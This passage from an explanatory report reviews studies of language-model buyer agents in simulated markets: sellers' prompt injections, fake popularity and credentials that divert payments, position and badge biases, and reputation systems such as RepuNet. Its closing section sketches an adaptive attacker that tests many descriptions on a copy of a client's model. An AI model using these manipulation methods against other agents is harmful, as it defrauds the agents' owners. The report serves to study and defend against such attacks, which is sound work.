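Fake popularity and fear work like ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing, except that the attacker puts the false claims in its advertisement instead of in witnesses' reports. It needs no false accounts and pays no fees, and a filter that checks witnesses' reports does not detect the claims because they appear only in the advertisement.

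Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made less than one of three possible payments to the manipulative business, although Gemini was more vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator, and fake credentials and popularity also worked well on the two small models. These results measure diverted payments, not money lost, and some of the payments may have bought a suitable meal.

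Resistance to these five texts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fixed the tactics in advance, so businesses could not replace the lies that failed with better ones.

#### The first offer

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. The third offer's share was often close to zero. The most balanced case was GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Order in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them about equally often.

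Taking the first offer does customers no harm if later ones are no better, so these percentages don't measure customers' losses. But they do give businesses a reason to invest in speed instead of quality, as Bansal and colleagues point out. Provider B, with its small, cheap model, might well reply before A. If the client accepts B's offer at once, it never considers A's better record. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together, but the client might then favour whichever was listed first.

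### Ratings, badges and position

The Magentic market had no ratings, reviews or refunds. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings directly. Agents saw a page of eight products in two rows of four and chose one for a typical buyer. The researchers took real Amazon listings from eight categories, including staplers and washing machines, then shuffled their positions and randomly altered their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Three models each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

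The researchers then fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U, where U is a sum of terms for price, rating, number of reviews, position, badges and the product itself. Huynh's simulated clients used the same kind of formula to decide when to try a stranger, but its exponent contained only expected utility, whereas the language models' choices also depended on things unrelated to quality.

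The table shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The figures for reviews and rows follow from the fitted coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
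| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, so it carried no information about quality, but the agents had no way to detect this. An operator that sells its endorsements or gives them out carelessly could therefore redirect a lot of business.

An extra 0.1 stars also let a seller raise its price without losing sales, by about a quarter when the buyer was Gemini, a third with Claude and 67% with GPT-4.1. If the same were true of data cleaning, C could charge a GPT-4.1 client about $67 instead of $40. The human bidders in the eBay postcard experiment paid only 8.1% more to a seller with an established record. Data cleaning may work differently from shopping for staplers, but a false rating costs less than a cent on Base and could be worth far more.

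Some agents also overlooked small differences in ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, always chose it. Larger differences reduced the errors.

Instructions helped only partly. Telling an agent to ignore position did little to reduce its position bias. Also telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when agents received a plain list of data instead of the web page. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini favoured the third.

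Allouah and colleagues conclude that correcting position bias probably requires changing the design, not just the instructions. For example, ordinary code could calculate the scores, discard providers below the client's threshold and shuffle the rest before the model sees them. The model would then judge only what code can't calculate, such as whether a provider's description fits the job.

Sellers can also gain customers by rewording their product descriptions, without lying or improving what they offer. In a further experiment, a second model rewrote one product's description under instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

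### Tests with newer models

All these percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier, and a single update can reverse a bias. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top row.

*Toolflation* (2026) studies newer buyers in a setting closer to a tool registry. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, choose tools over MCP. Each market has ten seller agents, all running on one of five models, and repeats over many rounds. The buyers make 166,320 choices, and the study compares how often they pick the first-listed tool with the 10% expected if position made no difference. According to its full title, these markets are distorted by sellers' spontaneous "generative engine optimization", which means tailoring text to make language models favour it. Sellers that do this are a harder test than the fixed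 descriptions in the Magentic market.

*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates 100 agents that buy and sell goods for their users over 30 days. In each of three base markets, all agents run on one model: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then save the market, switch 20 agents to another model and let trading continue, with every agent keeping its inventory and history. The three base markets, five replacement models and three sets of instructions give 45 versions. This design helps separate a model's effect from that of its trading partners, which is difficult when every agent in a market changes at once.

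### Cooperation with and without reputation

A reputation can also influence the agent it describes. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested this with a system called RepuNet. After two agents meet, each writes a short assessment of the other, with a score from −1 to 1. Each agent then decides whether to keep the connection and whether to gossip about the other. A listener rates how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's reputation. The language model makes all these judgements without a fixed formula such as the one the beta system uses.

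Twenty agents played three games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, each agent decides whether to accept some inconvenience for the community's benefit.
- In an investment game, one agent entrusts money to another, which can share the proceeds as agreed or break its promise.

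The table shows the average rate of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds of five runs.

| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. Without RepuNet, the cooperation rate was 9%, so even the altruists must have defected most of the time. With RepuNet, it was 93%, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated on at least 86% of their moves. Reputation therefore changed how agents behaved and didn't just identify those that were already cooperative. These runs used GPT-4o mini. In the same game, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 95% of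 the time with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

Gossip added little once agents kept reputations, probably because 20 agents who meet repeatedly can learn from their own experience. A client in an open market may never meet the same provider twice, so it would have to rely much more on what others report.

The agents' instructions made some of them selfish, but the experiment assigned no agent to attack the reputation system by slandering rivals, returning under a new name or praising itself through several identities. RepuNet isolates defectors by cutting their connections, so a defector that could freely create a new identity could start again.

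Another objection, from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), is that RepuNet depends on altruists placed there by the experimenters. In the paper's own system, ALIGN, all the agents are self-interested. They gossip by exchanging open-ended assessments instead of numerical ratings, so a message can describe the circumstances of a bad deal as well as report that it happened. The paper has a similar reservation about earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes on donation games, in which cooperation emerged only under favourable starting conditions.

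### Do model-written summaries favour praise?

In their work on RepuNet, Ren and colleagues used a program to classify each gossip message in the energy-saving game as positive, neutral or negative. About 90% of the gossip was positive, which they contrast with people's tendency to share more negative gossip. Agents who attracted more gossip also tended to have better reputations. Reid and colleagues cite RepuNet as evidence that language models give praise too much weight when they combine reports, but Ren and colleagues did not test this.

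This is weak evidence that the gossip was biased, because 85% of agents were participating by the end of that game, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. It is no evidence of bias in summaries, because nobody gave a model a known mixture of praise and complaints and checked what it left out.

Such a bias is still plausible, and it could lead clients to hire bad providers. Suppose a provider has two good jobs and eight bad ones, which gives it a beta score of 0.25. If a summary omitted five of the eight complaints, a client working from the summary would calculate 3/7, or 0.43, and hire the provider. Researchers could test for this bias directly by asking models to summarize sets of reports with known totals and comparing the summaries with those totals. Until someone does this, a registry can avoid the risk by counting the outcomes in ordinary code and showing the totals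 beside any summary.

### Making honesty stable

Some designers want honesty to survive even when agents copy whatever strategy earns the most. Xia and Wang mention a 2025 mechanism, by a different Wang and colleagues, that makes decentralised trust "evolutionarily stable under adversarial mutation". A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a small group that tries something else earns less and so shrinks.

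The data-cleaning market shows what this requires. Let x be the share of providers that cheat, h the chance that a client hires a given honest provider, and c the chance that it hires a given cheat. An honest provider earns $10 per job and a cheat $40. In the standard model of imitation, called replicator dynamics, the share of cheats changes at a rate proportional to

x × (1 − x) × (40c − 10h)

Cheating dies out only if h is more than four times c. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of whether language-model clients would be this selective. If two providers differed only in their ratings, the honest one would need a lead of 0.17 stars with GPT-4.1, 0.26 with Gemini and 0.28 with Claude to meet this condition. If the cheat also had an "Overall Pick" badge, the honest provider would need a lead of 0.26 to 0.61 stars. These figures assume that agents choose services as they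 choose products and that ratings are accurate.

This kind of stability applies only against a small group of newcomers, but an attacker with free identities can enter as a large one. If cheats praise each other, c may rise with their number, so a market that can resist a few cheats may fail against many. The model also assumes that strategies spread because they earn more, whereas an attacker may accept losses for months to prepare for one large theft.

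### Adaptive attackers, real stakes and long runs

An attacker that learns from failure is much harder to resist than one with a fixed script. Such an attacker might have a language model write hundreds of descriptions for B, test them on a copy of the client's model and publish the most effective one. Allouah and colleagues tried only one rewrite per product in their seller experiments. An attacker could also combine repeated rewriting with false ratings and several identities, but this combination was not tested in those experiments, the Magentic market or RepuNet.

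These three studies also used simulated money. A language model can choose between two sellers without real money, but real money gives attackers a reason to put in time and effort. Real losses would also lead owners to change their agents' instructions, set spending limits or approve large purchases themselves. A simulation with fixed instructions could therefore underestimate both the attacks and the defences.

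Agents in the Magentic market and in Allouah and colleagues' experiments made isolated purchases, with no history of earlier deals to learn from. RepuNet's agents did build up histories, but the researchers ended each experiment once cooperation had stabilised. If an agent built up trust before cheating, as some sellers did in Kerr and Cohen's simulations, the experiment might end before it cheated.
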